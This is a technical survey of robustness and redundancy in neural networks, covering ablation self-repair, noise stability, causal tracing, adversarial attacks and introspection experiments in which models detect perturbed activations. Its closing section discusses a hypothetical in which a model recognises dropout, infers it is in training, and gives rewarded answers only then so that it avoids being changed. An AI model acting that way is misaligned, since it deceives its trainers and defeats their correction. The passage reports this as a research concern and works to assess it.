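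Deletion tests only one level of disruption, so it can't distinguish a unit that switches on when the core fails from one that always responds in proportion. The straight lines suggest a proportional response. On this view, the model has no special mechanism for handling failures, and deletion only reveals an opposing influence that was already there.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Seven of the ten heads that two name movers could influence followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the predicted name, and the next steepest was −0.13. Mean ablation produced a dose outside the range −1 to +1 in 40% of pairs for one name mover and 8% for the other.

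This weakens earlier reports in two ways. Amounts of self-repair from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies deleted components in different ways and so perturbed the model by different amounts. Some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found may also come from the replacement values rather than from the model. This doesn't affect the basic observation that deleting a component often does less damage than its direct effect would predict.

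However, a large dose can occur even when the replacement activation is normal. In the pair with values 4.6 and 4.2, the replacement value of 4 is ordinary for the neuron, and the dose is large only because the two statements differ so little. The zero in the first example is more likely to be abnormal if the neuron's activation is rarely near zero.

A negative slope doesn't rule out redundancy either. At a dose of 0, the core gives no information about which statement is true, so a unit that still supports the right verdict must get that information another way. Such a unit is a partial backup even if its response is perfectly linear, so the intercept is more relevant to redundancy than the slope. In the Mary and John task, deleting name movers and backups together does outsized damage, which also suggests that the backups do more than stop opposing the answer.

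Patrawala and colleagues, who found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other, saw a similar combination. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that contribution and wrote partly in the same direction. Ending the opposition alone would have brought the similarity between the two to about zero, so the next layer seems to have replaced some of what was missing.

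Because the extra doses lay between the fitted ones, the dose results show that the response is smooth but can't rule out a gentle curve. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that units that really do switch on after a deletion could exist elsewhere. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. This doesn't contradict the 30% estimate, because replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deletion does.

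### Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a whole layer removes far more than deleting one head, yet models often still predict well. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested them on a million tokens. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, probably because later layers depend on it to turn raw tokens into a usable form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported the same contrast, finding that deleting any single layer except the first barely reduced performance.

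Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers' contributions and changes only their order, so this result suggests that many neighbouring layers don't depend closely on each other's output. They may still compute different things, because swapping two layers that add unrelated features to the residual stream could also do little harm.

Lad and colleagues propose that the model works partly like an ensemble, in which many short paths through the layers each contribute to the prediction. Losing one path then does limited damage. But deleting a layer could also be harmless because the layer does little for most tokens, and an average over a million tokens would hide the few for which it is essential.

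GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia to having layers deleted. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout in training made GPT-2 more redundant, but they also point out that each of its layers has fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### Why tolerating noise doesn't imply tolerating deletion

Small noise measures the response close to the original activation, while deletion makes one large change in a chosen place. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits, and noise in its output changes that contribution by 0.2. The loss at the output depends on how later layers respond:

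| Response of later layers | Effect of the noise | Loss from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression that always cancels 75% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| A backup that starts only once most of the signal has gone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A plateau that removes changes smaller than 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

A model can pass either test and fail the other, because the backup doesn't protect against the noise and the plateau doesn't protect against deletion. Proportional suppression reduces the effects of both without involving a copy of the answer, so passing both tests wouldn't prove that the model stores anything twice.

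Random dropout also almost never deletes a whole component. If a head's output has 64 entries, dropout at 0.1 would zero all of them on average once in 10⁶⁴ runs. On the other hand, deleting one head leaves its backups intact, while dropout throughout the model disturbs both the head and the backups that could replace it.

Normalisation also affects deletion and noise differently. Deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges the remaining components' contributions to the logits, which hides part of the damage. Noise tends to lengthen the stream, so normalisation shrinks the original signal and can add slightly to the damage. Dropout at 0.1 on the final residual stream, for example, lengthens it by about 5% on average, and normalisation then shrinks the original signal by about 5%.

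## Noise inside the network compared with changes to the input

Researchers can also test robustness by changing the input. They can replace tokens, search for the small change that worsens the model's output the most (an adversarial attack), or add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

| Test | What changes | Could it come from real text? | Average or worst case |
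|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | One or more tokens | Yes, if the new token fits the sentence; a random token usually makes nonsense | Average |
| Adversarial search | Tokens or pixels chosen to do the most damage | It is a valid input, but may never occur naturally | Worst |
| Gaussian noise on embeddings | The vectors of chosen tokens before the first layer | No | Average |
| Noise or dropout at a hidden layer | An activation partway through the network | Almost never | Average |

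Changing the input can change the correct answer. If "Paris" becomes "Rome" in a question about which country a city is in, the model should change its answer. Hidden-layer noise leaves the question unchanged, so ideally the answer stays the same. Token replacement also can't make changes as small as Gaussian noise with a very small σ, because even the closest substitute has a clearly different embedding.

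### Robust on average, fragile in the worst case

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens, to sort small photographs into ten classes. One version classified 89.1% of the original pictures correctly, and 77.2% after random corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated weather. Its accuracy fell to 13.8% under an adversarial search that could change each colour value by at most 2/255, less than 1% of the range. Training had included dropout at a rate of 0.1, which evidently gave little protection.

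The search computes which way to move each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. A linear approximation shows why this is much more effective than random noise. A small change δ to the input changes the difference between two logits by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of that difference. If δ has length ε, the difference can change by at most ε‖g‖, but a random δ in n dimensions typically changes it by only about ε‖g‖/√n. These pictures have 3,072 colour values, so random noise has to be about 55 times as long to have the same effect.

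At a hidden layer with 4,096 entries, a model could also tolerate a Gaussian noise vector about 64 times as long as the shortest one that changes its answer. Tolerance of random noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness in the worst case.

### Average sensitivity

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, compare two measures of the average response to input changes. Both come from the study of functions whose n inputs are each +1 or −1. For such a function f, the influence of input i is

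Infᵢ = E[((f(x) − f(x with xᵢ flipped)) / 2)²].

The average sensitivity I is the sum of all the influences. If the output is also +1 or −1, the influence of xᵢ is the probability that flipping it changes the output. A function that copies one input has I = 1. The parity function multiplies all n inputs, so every flip changes the output and I = n.

Any function of this kind is a sum of products of its inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

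½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of a term is the number of inputs in it, and the mass Wₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients at degree k. Average sensitivity is the sum of k·Wₖ. Here W₁ = ¾ and W₃ = ¼, so the average sensitivity is 1.5. A low average sensitivity means most of the mass is at low degrees, so the function has few complicated interactions between inputs.

Low average sensitivity also limits how many inputs can matter. According to Friedgut's theorem, a function with +1 or −1 outputs is close to one that depends on a limited number of inputs, but the limit grows exponentially with I. Haris and colleagues argue that this limit is too loose for language models. They used gradients to measure the influence of each token in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on texts of 256 tokens. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas they calculated that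 the theorem allows up to 1,024.

That comparison means little, because at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence. Influence is still concentrated, since five tokens with at least a tenth each account for at least half of it, whereas an even split would give each token 0.4%. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, and every token had some influence. Disturbing one random token would therefore usually produce a small response, while disturbing the last token, as in the tests that revealed plateaus, would produce a larger one.

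### Noise stability

Noise stability measures the effect of disturbing all the inputs at once. Let X be a vector of independent standard normal numbers and Z another, independent of X. Then

Y = ρX + √(1−ρ²) · Z

is a noisy copy of X, with a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. The noise stability of f is

Stab(f) = E[f(X) · f(Y)].

Ordinary Gaussian noise makes a vector longer, but this formula scales X down before adding the noise, so Y has the same distribution as X. In high dimensions, the cosine of the angle between X and Y is about ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the angle is about 26°, the same as for dropout at a rate of 0.19.

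With real-valued inputs, the Hermite polynomials replace the products, and each again has a degree. Stability is the sum of ρᵏWₖ over all degrees k. At ρ = 0.9, a term of degree 1 keeps 90% of its mass in this sum and a term of degree 15 keeps 21%, so a very stable function can't have much mass at high degrees.

To turn this into a bound, scale f so that its total mass is 1, and let M be the mass at degree T or higher. The lower degrees contribute at most 1 − M to the stability, and the rest contribute at most ρᵀM, so

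Stab(f) ≤ 1 − (1 − ρᵀ)M.

If the stability is at least 1 − δ, it follows that M ≤ δ/(1 − ρᵀ). For any ε larger than δ, M is therefore at most ε once ρᵀ ≤ 1 − δ/ε, which means

T ≥ log(1/(1 − δ/ε)) / log(1/ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.223/0.105 = 2.1, so T is 3. A function with a stability of at least 0.99 at this noise level has at most 5% of its mass at degree 3 or higher. (The main text of the paper prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down. This makes the limit negative, so even T = 0 would qualify, and the function's entire mass would be at most 5% of itself. The proof in the appendix has the correct version.)

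Haris and colleagues used both measures to bound the mass at degree 15 or higher for inputs of 256 tokens:

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |

They describe the stability bound as more accurate. It is 2 to 10 times tighter, but they didn't measure the true mass, so they can't tell how close either bound is to it.

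High stability also isn't always a good sign. A constant function has all its mass at degree 0 and is perfectly stable, as is a model that gives the same answer to every question. The parity of k inputs has a stability of only ρᵏ, so a model that has learned it correctly must have the same low stability. When Haris and colleagues trained a transformer on parity, the model's stability started high and fell towards parity's value. The fall began before the model's error on new examples dropped.

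### What the theory leaves out

Haris and colleagues also calculated how noise affects single layers. In one idealised attention layer, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and the output's stability is proportional to ρ. In another, with random weights, each token attends to a single arbitrary token. Noise can change which token that is, so the stability is also proportional to the probability that it stays the same. A small change in attention scores can therefore replace everything a token receives.

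For a ReLU, the formula is

E[ReLU(X) · ReLU(Y)] = (√(1−ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / 2π.

Haris and colleagues apply a linear approximation of this formula repeatedly and conclude that stability in a deep MLP network falls to about 0.2. But even without noise, at ρ = 1, the formula gives 0.5, because a ReLU halves the average square of its input. If we correct for this halving, the outputs for ρ = 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 0.91, so the layer has hardly changed how similar the two vectors are.

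The theory describes a simplified transformer without residual connections or layer normalisation. Even in simulations of that model, stability fell to zero where the formula predicted that it would level off. Haris and colleagues attribute this to the outputs shrinking from layer to layer. In a real transformer, normalisation would restore the lost scale and the residual stream would carry the signal past each block, so the calculated decline with depth is probably a poor guide to such models.

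### Training a model to be stable

Residual connections and layer normalisation were present in the training experiments. Haris and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a high value of

Σᵢ M(X)ᵢ · M(Y)ᵢ,

where M(X)ᵢ is the probability of output i for the original input. Y is a copy that keeps each token with probability (1+ρ)/2 and otherwise replaces it with a random one. The theory is about Gaussian noise, but this training method uses token replacement, and a lot of it. At ρ = 0.25, it redraws 37.5% of the tokens.

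Two of the tasks show grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly long after its progress on them has stalled. On addition modulo 113, the stability term reduced the training needed from about 4,500 iterations to 3,300, a speed-up of about 35%. The speed-up on parity was about the same. In the third task, next-token prediction on Wikipedia text, the model reached 70% accuracy after about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, which Haris and colleagues report as a 75% speed-up. The 35% and 75% figures aren't comparable, because 35% is an increase in speed, equivalent to about 27% fewer iterations, while 75% is a reduction in iterations, equivalent to training four times as fast.

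The language model was tiny, with 30 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 500 and 1,000 training examples of 20 tokens each, so the result may not carry over to normal models. The term also rewards confident predictions. If the model assigns 50% probability to each of two outputs for both X and Y, the sum is 0.5, but if it assigns 100% to the same output for both, the sum is 1. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from sharper predictions rather than stability.

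### Noise on embeddings in causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where language models store facts. They used noise to remove information from the input, then looked for the parts of the network that could bring the answer back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

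1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower" and run the model again, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one of the stored activations back.

If the model outputs "Paris" again, the restored activation carries enough information to produce the answer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. If the embeddings' entries average about zero, the noise rotates each vector by around 72°, as much as dropout at a rate of 0.9 does.

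*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that with slightly less noise than usual, the model can recover the right answer even when no activations are restored. The usual noise level therefore seems close to the limit of what the model tolerates, where small differences in σ can change the result.

Meng and colleagues found that the MLP blocks in the early-middle layers were the most effective at restoring facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject (for example, "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") instead of adding noise. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J,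 however, replacement gave the sharper result.

The two methods also gave different results about which attention heads matter in the Mary and John task. With noise, one head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small appeared to harm the prediction, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The head's normal attention pattern had also largely disappeared. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the name instead, the name-mover heads kept their usual pattern, but with the two names' roles swapped. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by creating inputs unlike any it has learned to process. They call this evidence tentative, but recommend replacement.

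Part of the disagreement may arise simply because strong noise removes more information than swapping the subject. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous building in a European capital. Strong noise removes that too, so a restored activation has more to bring back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* similarly points out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden can't reveal components that respond to any political leader. A higher peak with noise therefore doesn't prove that noise exaggerates the MLPs' role.

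Researchers still use both approaches. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) uses noise of three standard deviations. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) replaces activations with averages or with values from related inputs, rather than using noise or zeros.

Causal tracing can find copies of a fact that deletion misses. If two MLP blocks each hold the same fact, deleting either one may do no harm, but restoring either one may bring the answer back. However, restoring either of two layers also works if one simply passes the fact to the next, so success at both doesn't prove that there are two copies.

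### Superposition and adversarial attacks

Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, because an attacker can coordinate the interference between features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with another feature, B, by 0.1 (the cosine between their directions), and each changes by 0.05. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the interference cancels and the reading for B typically changes by 0.05. An attacker can choose the signs so that the interference adds up to 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of 1/3 in the error-correcting function from the theory section. A network could therefore remove random interference reliably and still fail under attack.

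Experiments on toy networks support this account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by varying how often the features were active. Vulnerability increased with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Stevinson and colleagues built small classifiers with two dimensions and increased the number of classes per dimension from one to four. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. In similar networks, the attacks closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

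Stevinson and colleagues' results for vision transformers are weaker. They controlled superposition by narrowing the layer just before classification. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. But accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, so reducing superposition in this layer gave almost no protection. Superposition there seems to determine what form the attacks take more than whether they succeed. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Superposition in earlier layers, which they didn't control, could also play a part.

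### Why robust training can reduce superposition

Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a convolutional image network (not a transformer). But sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately at the same sparsity, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

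Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of effective features in image networks. The number as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small pictures, the count fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in late ones. They suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't. This may explain Gorton and Lewis's result, since their ResNet-18 had the harder task of classifying ImageNet pictures.

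In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small disturbances can overwhelm. With fewer features to represent, the network needs less superposition. Elimadi tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, with 30 features made strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 made weak (multiplied by 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Normal training dropped none at the two highest levels.

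The match is less surprising given how strong the attacks were. Their length was a tenth of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. The attacks therefore had a length of roughly 1 or more, at least about five times the largest value a weak feature could have, so the network could hardly have preserved the weak features under attack. Real features probably don't fall into two such clearly separated groups, and Elimadi lists tests on real models as the next step.

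None of these studies attacked a language model. Bereska and colleagues measured superposition in one, Pythia-70M, but tested adversarial training only on image networks, and Stevinson and colleagues attacked transformers that classify images. The toy result still matters for redundancy, because Elimadi's networks became more robust by storing less, without duplicating anything. The number of features also fell in the parity experiment with dropout, where Bereska and colleagues suspected redundancy, so a lower count alone doesn't show that a network has added copies.

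## Asking language models whether their activations were disturbed

When noise leaves an output unchanged, later layers may have removed the noise, or the answer may not have depended on whatever the noise altered. To distinguish these cases, Fornasiere and colleagues asked models about the noise itself. If a model can report a disturbance, some trace of it must have reached the answer.

The researchers tested eight instruction-tuned models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They applied dropout or Gaussian noise at every layer, but only to the tokens of one sentence. They then asked a question without dropout or noise, so information about the disturbance could reach the answer only through attention to earlier tokens. Each question had a fixed set of answers, and the researchers recorded the model's most likely next token without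 letting it write out any reasoning first.

### Locating the disturbed sentence

In the first task, the model read the same sentence twice, labelled A and B. The researchers disturbed one copy and asked the model which one they had disturbed. With a strong enough disturbance, accuracy was about 80% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Short sentences were harder, probably because they contain fewer disturbed tokens for the model to attend to. Olmo scored below 50% when the disturbance was weak because it often answered "neither", which wasn't one of the options.

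The researchers tested whether the disturbance simply makes a model more likely to name the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. They used two sentences on different topics, disturbed one, and asked something like which sentence was about animals. The models kept answering correctly until the disturbance became very strong, which rules out a general bias towards naming the disturbed sentence.

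Noise might also make a sentence less probable to the model, which could then identify the disturbed copy by choosing the less probable one. To check this, Fornasiere and colleagues compared the probability that each model gave to the sentence's own tokens with and without the disturbance. In most models, disturbing the second copy made it more probable, so a model that always chose the less probable copy would do badly. However, a model could use a consistent rise in probability as a clue just as well as a fall, so the result doesn't rule out every use of probability. The researchers speculate that models track how far activations are from their normal values, but they did not test this.

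### How they set the strengths

The topic questions also determined which strengths the researchers used in the other tasks. For each model, the range starts at about the weakest disturbance it could locate and ends at the strongest one under which it still answered at least 95% of the topic questions correctly. These are the ranges for two versions of Olmo 3.1 32B:

| Version | Dropout rate p | Gaussian noise σ |
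|---|---|---|
| Base model (before post-training) | 0.06–0.72 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Final model | 0.26–0.66 | 0.02–0.08 |

In the final model, dropout in this range moves each block output by 0.6 to 1.4 times its length. The researchers set the range for each model separately, so "the strongest noise" damages comprehension about equally in every model, though the amount of noise may differ.

### Reporting a disturbance without a comparison

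Locating a disturbance is relatively easy because the model can compare two copies of the same text. In the second task, the model read only one sentence and answered whether the researchers had disturbed its activations. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. Most models answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger, reaching at least 66% for the strongest dropout and at least 95.9% for the strongest noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did worse.

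Noise might make a model say "yes" to any yes-or-no question, so the researchers disturbed the sentence in the same way and asked 12 unrelated questions. Four had the answer "no", such as whether an English sentence was in French. No model said "yes" to these more than 17.1% of the time, and six of the eight stayed at or below 6.4%. Four had the answer "yes", and most models said "yes" only slightly less often as the disturbance grew. The last four had no knowable answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, and the models' answers to these differed according to their general tendency to say "yes".

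This rules out a bias strong enough to make the model answer "yes" to any question, but a weaker bias could have gone undetected on the first four questions. Suppose noise raises the logit of "yes" by 3 relative to "no". If the logit difference starts at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. If it starts at −8, as it might for an obviously false statement, the probability stays below 1%. Questions without a knowable answer are a fairer comparison because the model has less reason to be certain.

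*Detecting the Disturbance* avoids this problem by comparing the logits directly. The disturbance was a concept vector, a direction that represents a word such as "dust". Adding it to a sentence in Llama 3.1 8B shifted the logits towards "yes" by almost the same amount whether the question was about the disturbance or about an obvious falsehood. In the strongest case, the shifts were 3.19 and 3.22. For that model and that kind of disturbance, the apparent detection was entirely a bias towards "yes".

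Olmo showed the opposite bias. It could locate a disturbance but rarely reported one, so Fornasiere and colleagues tested its earlier versions. The base model answered the yes-or-no question at chance. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, it answered "yes" more often as the noise got stronger. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, Olmo answered "no" more often, especially on the coin-flip type of question. It had apparently learned to answer "no" when unsure, rather than to deny disturbances in particular.

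The researchers conclude that DPO left Olmo's sensitivity intact. That conclusion seems to need a small qualification, because in their ranges the weakest dropout Olmo could locate rose from 0.06 before DPO to 0.26 after it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a different pattern for concept vectors in the same model. Before DPO, Olmo was no more likely to report a vector when one was present than when none was. After DPO, it was about 10 percentage points more likely to do so. The experiments differ in both the disturbance and the question. Choosing between A and B doesn't require answering "yes", which may be why the base model could locate noise almost perfectly and still fail the yes-or-no test.

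### Telling dropout from noise

In the third task, the model read one sentence and had to name the disturbance as "dropout" or "noise", with no examples to learn from. Most models were above chance on average, but their accuracy often fell as the disturbance got stronger. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both kinds as the strength increased.

Qwen3-32B had only limited success because it strongly preferred the answer "dropout". At the lowest strengths, it answered "noise" in 4.4% of the noise trials and at most 4.2% of the dropout trials. At the highest, the figures were 14.5% and at most 1%, for an average accuracy of only about 57%. The words "masking" and "jitter" worked much better because the model had no strong preference between them. With them, it correctly identified up to 86.7% of the noise trials.

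Both accuracy curves rose in two of the eight models, about as many as chance would produce if each curve were equally likely to rise or fall. The researchers therefore gave both Qwen models about 50 other pairs of labels, such as X and Y, rotation and permutation, or vanilla and chocolate, while still applying only dropout and noise. By chance, both curves should have risen for about 12 pairs, but they did so only for synonyms of the correct labels. This makes coincidence unlikely and rules out the explanation that the disturbance merely favours the first or second option.

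It is still unclear how the models connect a disturbance to a word. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a simple classifier could easily distinguish dropout from noise in the activations. They are puzzled that a model's knowledge of the *word* "dropout", which it learned from text, should match the effect of dropout on its own activations. This match looks rather narrow, because one control pair, "blanking" and "fuzzing", didn't produce the double rise even though the words mean nearly the same as "masking" and "jitter".

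In the last task, the researchers first showed the model labelled examples of each disturbance. Most models improved with more examples, and three averaged over 75% accuracy, while Llama stayed near chance. With one example of each kind, Qwen3-32B was near chance when both disturbances were weak but reached at least 60% when both were strong, so the model wasn't just matching one label to the stronger disturbance.

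The researchers then swapped the labels, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". Models that had learned the correct labels could also learn the wrong ones, so part of what they learned was an arbitrary link between a signal and a label. But they learned the wrong labels less well or more slowly. In Qwen3-32B, swapping the labels X and Y made much less difference, and the direction of the effect depended on which disturbance was stronger. This contrast supports the idea that the Qwen models already associated the disturbances with the right words. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly, even though it had failed to name the disturbances without examples.

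### How a trace of the noise reaches the answer

Attention can carry a trace of a disturbance to later tokens before the disturbed activation recovers. *Detecting the Disturbance*, which found that the residual stream partly recovers, also tracked attention from the last token of the prompt. After the researchers disturbed one of five sentences at layer 2, each of the 32 heads in layer 3 increased its attention to that sentence more than to any other. The model could identify the disturbed sentence among ten up to 88% of the time when the disturbance was in an early layer, but did no better than chance when it was in layer 11 or later.

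Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, looked for the attention heads responsible for reporting where a disturbance occurred. They added a concept vector at one of ten tokens in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers gave the two groups of heads outputs from runs with different disturbed positions, the model's answer matched the later heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the middle heads' position in 3% to 5%.

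When Zou and colleagues instead added random vectors of the same length at a single token, the models located them less often than chance. This is compatible with the results for dropout and noise, which Fornasiere and colleagues applied to a whole sentence in every layer. Models can also locate random vectors added at a single layer if the vectors are large and cover the whole sentence. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to one of nine sentences, at the first layer of the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3. The vector had a random direction in half of the trials and was a concept vector in the other half. The model located 89.6% of the disturbances overall.

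They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation at the last token, to locate the disturbed sentence. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe located it 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). The probe reached 37.2% in the untrained network, so the architecture alone carries some trace of the disturbance forward. Fornasiere and colleagues also found that Olmo's ability to locate noise stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose only towards the end. Training therefore seems to teach the model to use a trace that is already available.

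Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed, and none answered better than chance. In the two models for which the strength of the changes was carefully calibrated, a linear probe detected them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. After fine-tuning on the task, a model could report such changes almost perfectly. A model's failure to report noise is therefore not evidence that later layers removed it.

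### A stable answer can coexist with surviving noise

Within the ranges Fornasiere and colleagues chose, the models answered at least 95% of the topic questions correctly and could also identify which sentence had been disturbed. Someone who tested robustness with only the topic questions might conclude that the network had removed the noise, even though enough of it remained to determine the answer to a different question.

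A direction that doesn't affect the model's answer about the topic can still affect its answer about the disturbance, just as some directions matter only for some inputs. This can happen without a second copy of the topic or any error correction.

A linear probe can show that a disturbance left a trace in the model's activations, but not that the model can use that trace. A correct report from the model shows both, though it doesn't show whether the model used the noise itself or some side effect, such as weaker features in the disturbed sentence.

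The experiment is less informative about error correction. The researchers added noise in every layer, so attention could read fresh noise at each one before later layers could remove it. A layer might still be able to erase noise that was added only once, much earlier. The partial recovery in *Detecting the Disturbance* is consistent with this. A model could also correct errors at one token and still give a correct report at another.

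The topic questions were also easy. A sentence about a dog chasing a ball contains several clues that it is about animals, so the model can still answer correctly when individual words are considerably damaged. Near the top of the range of noise strengths, up to 5% of the topic answers were already wrong. The clearest evidence comes from strengths in the middle, where the model still answered the topic questions correctly and could already locate the noise.

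### The debate about introspection

Experiments of this kind began as tests of introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an "injected thought". At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector. Random vectors had to be larger for the model to detect them, and even then it reported only 9 of 100.

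Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test in two large open models and argue that models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the reports are about activations at all. Some models reported an injected thought even when the researchers had only added text telling them to be obsessed with a topic.

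General sensitivity to anything unusual could also explain most of the detection results for dropout and noise, but not how the two Qwen models told them apart. With either explanation, the consequence for robustness is the same, because a model can react to a disturbance only if it has left some trace.

### Could a model recognise training by its dropout?

Fornasiere and colleagues raise the safety concern that a model that recognises dropout could in principle infer that it is in training. Dropout is normally on only during training, so the model could infer this even without clues in the text. If the model's own answer differs from the one training rewards, giving its own answer in training leads to an update that changes it. A model that can tell when it is in training could avoid this by giving the rewarded answer then and its own answer later.

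The experiment did not test this hypothesis. The researchers asked models about disturbances but didn't check whether the models behaved differently under dropout or connected it with training. The four models in an earlier version of the study were trained without dropout or added noise, according to their technical reports. The questions the researchers leave for future work include whether a model trained with dropout would recognise it better.

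Real training also differs from the test in ways that could make recognition harder. Dropout in training affects every token, so there is no undisturbed sentence for comparison. A common rate is 0.1, well below the 0.26 at which the final Olmo model's range begins. For a model that has only processed text with dropout, the absence of dropout would be unusual, so the model might instead recognise that training was over, which would serve the same purpose.

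Fornasiere and colleagues consider the signal relatively easy to remove. Training without dropout would remove it entirely, and many developers of large models already train this way.
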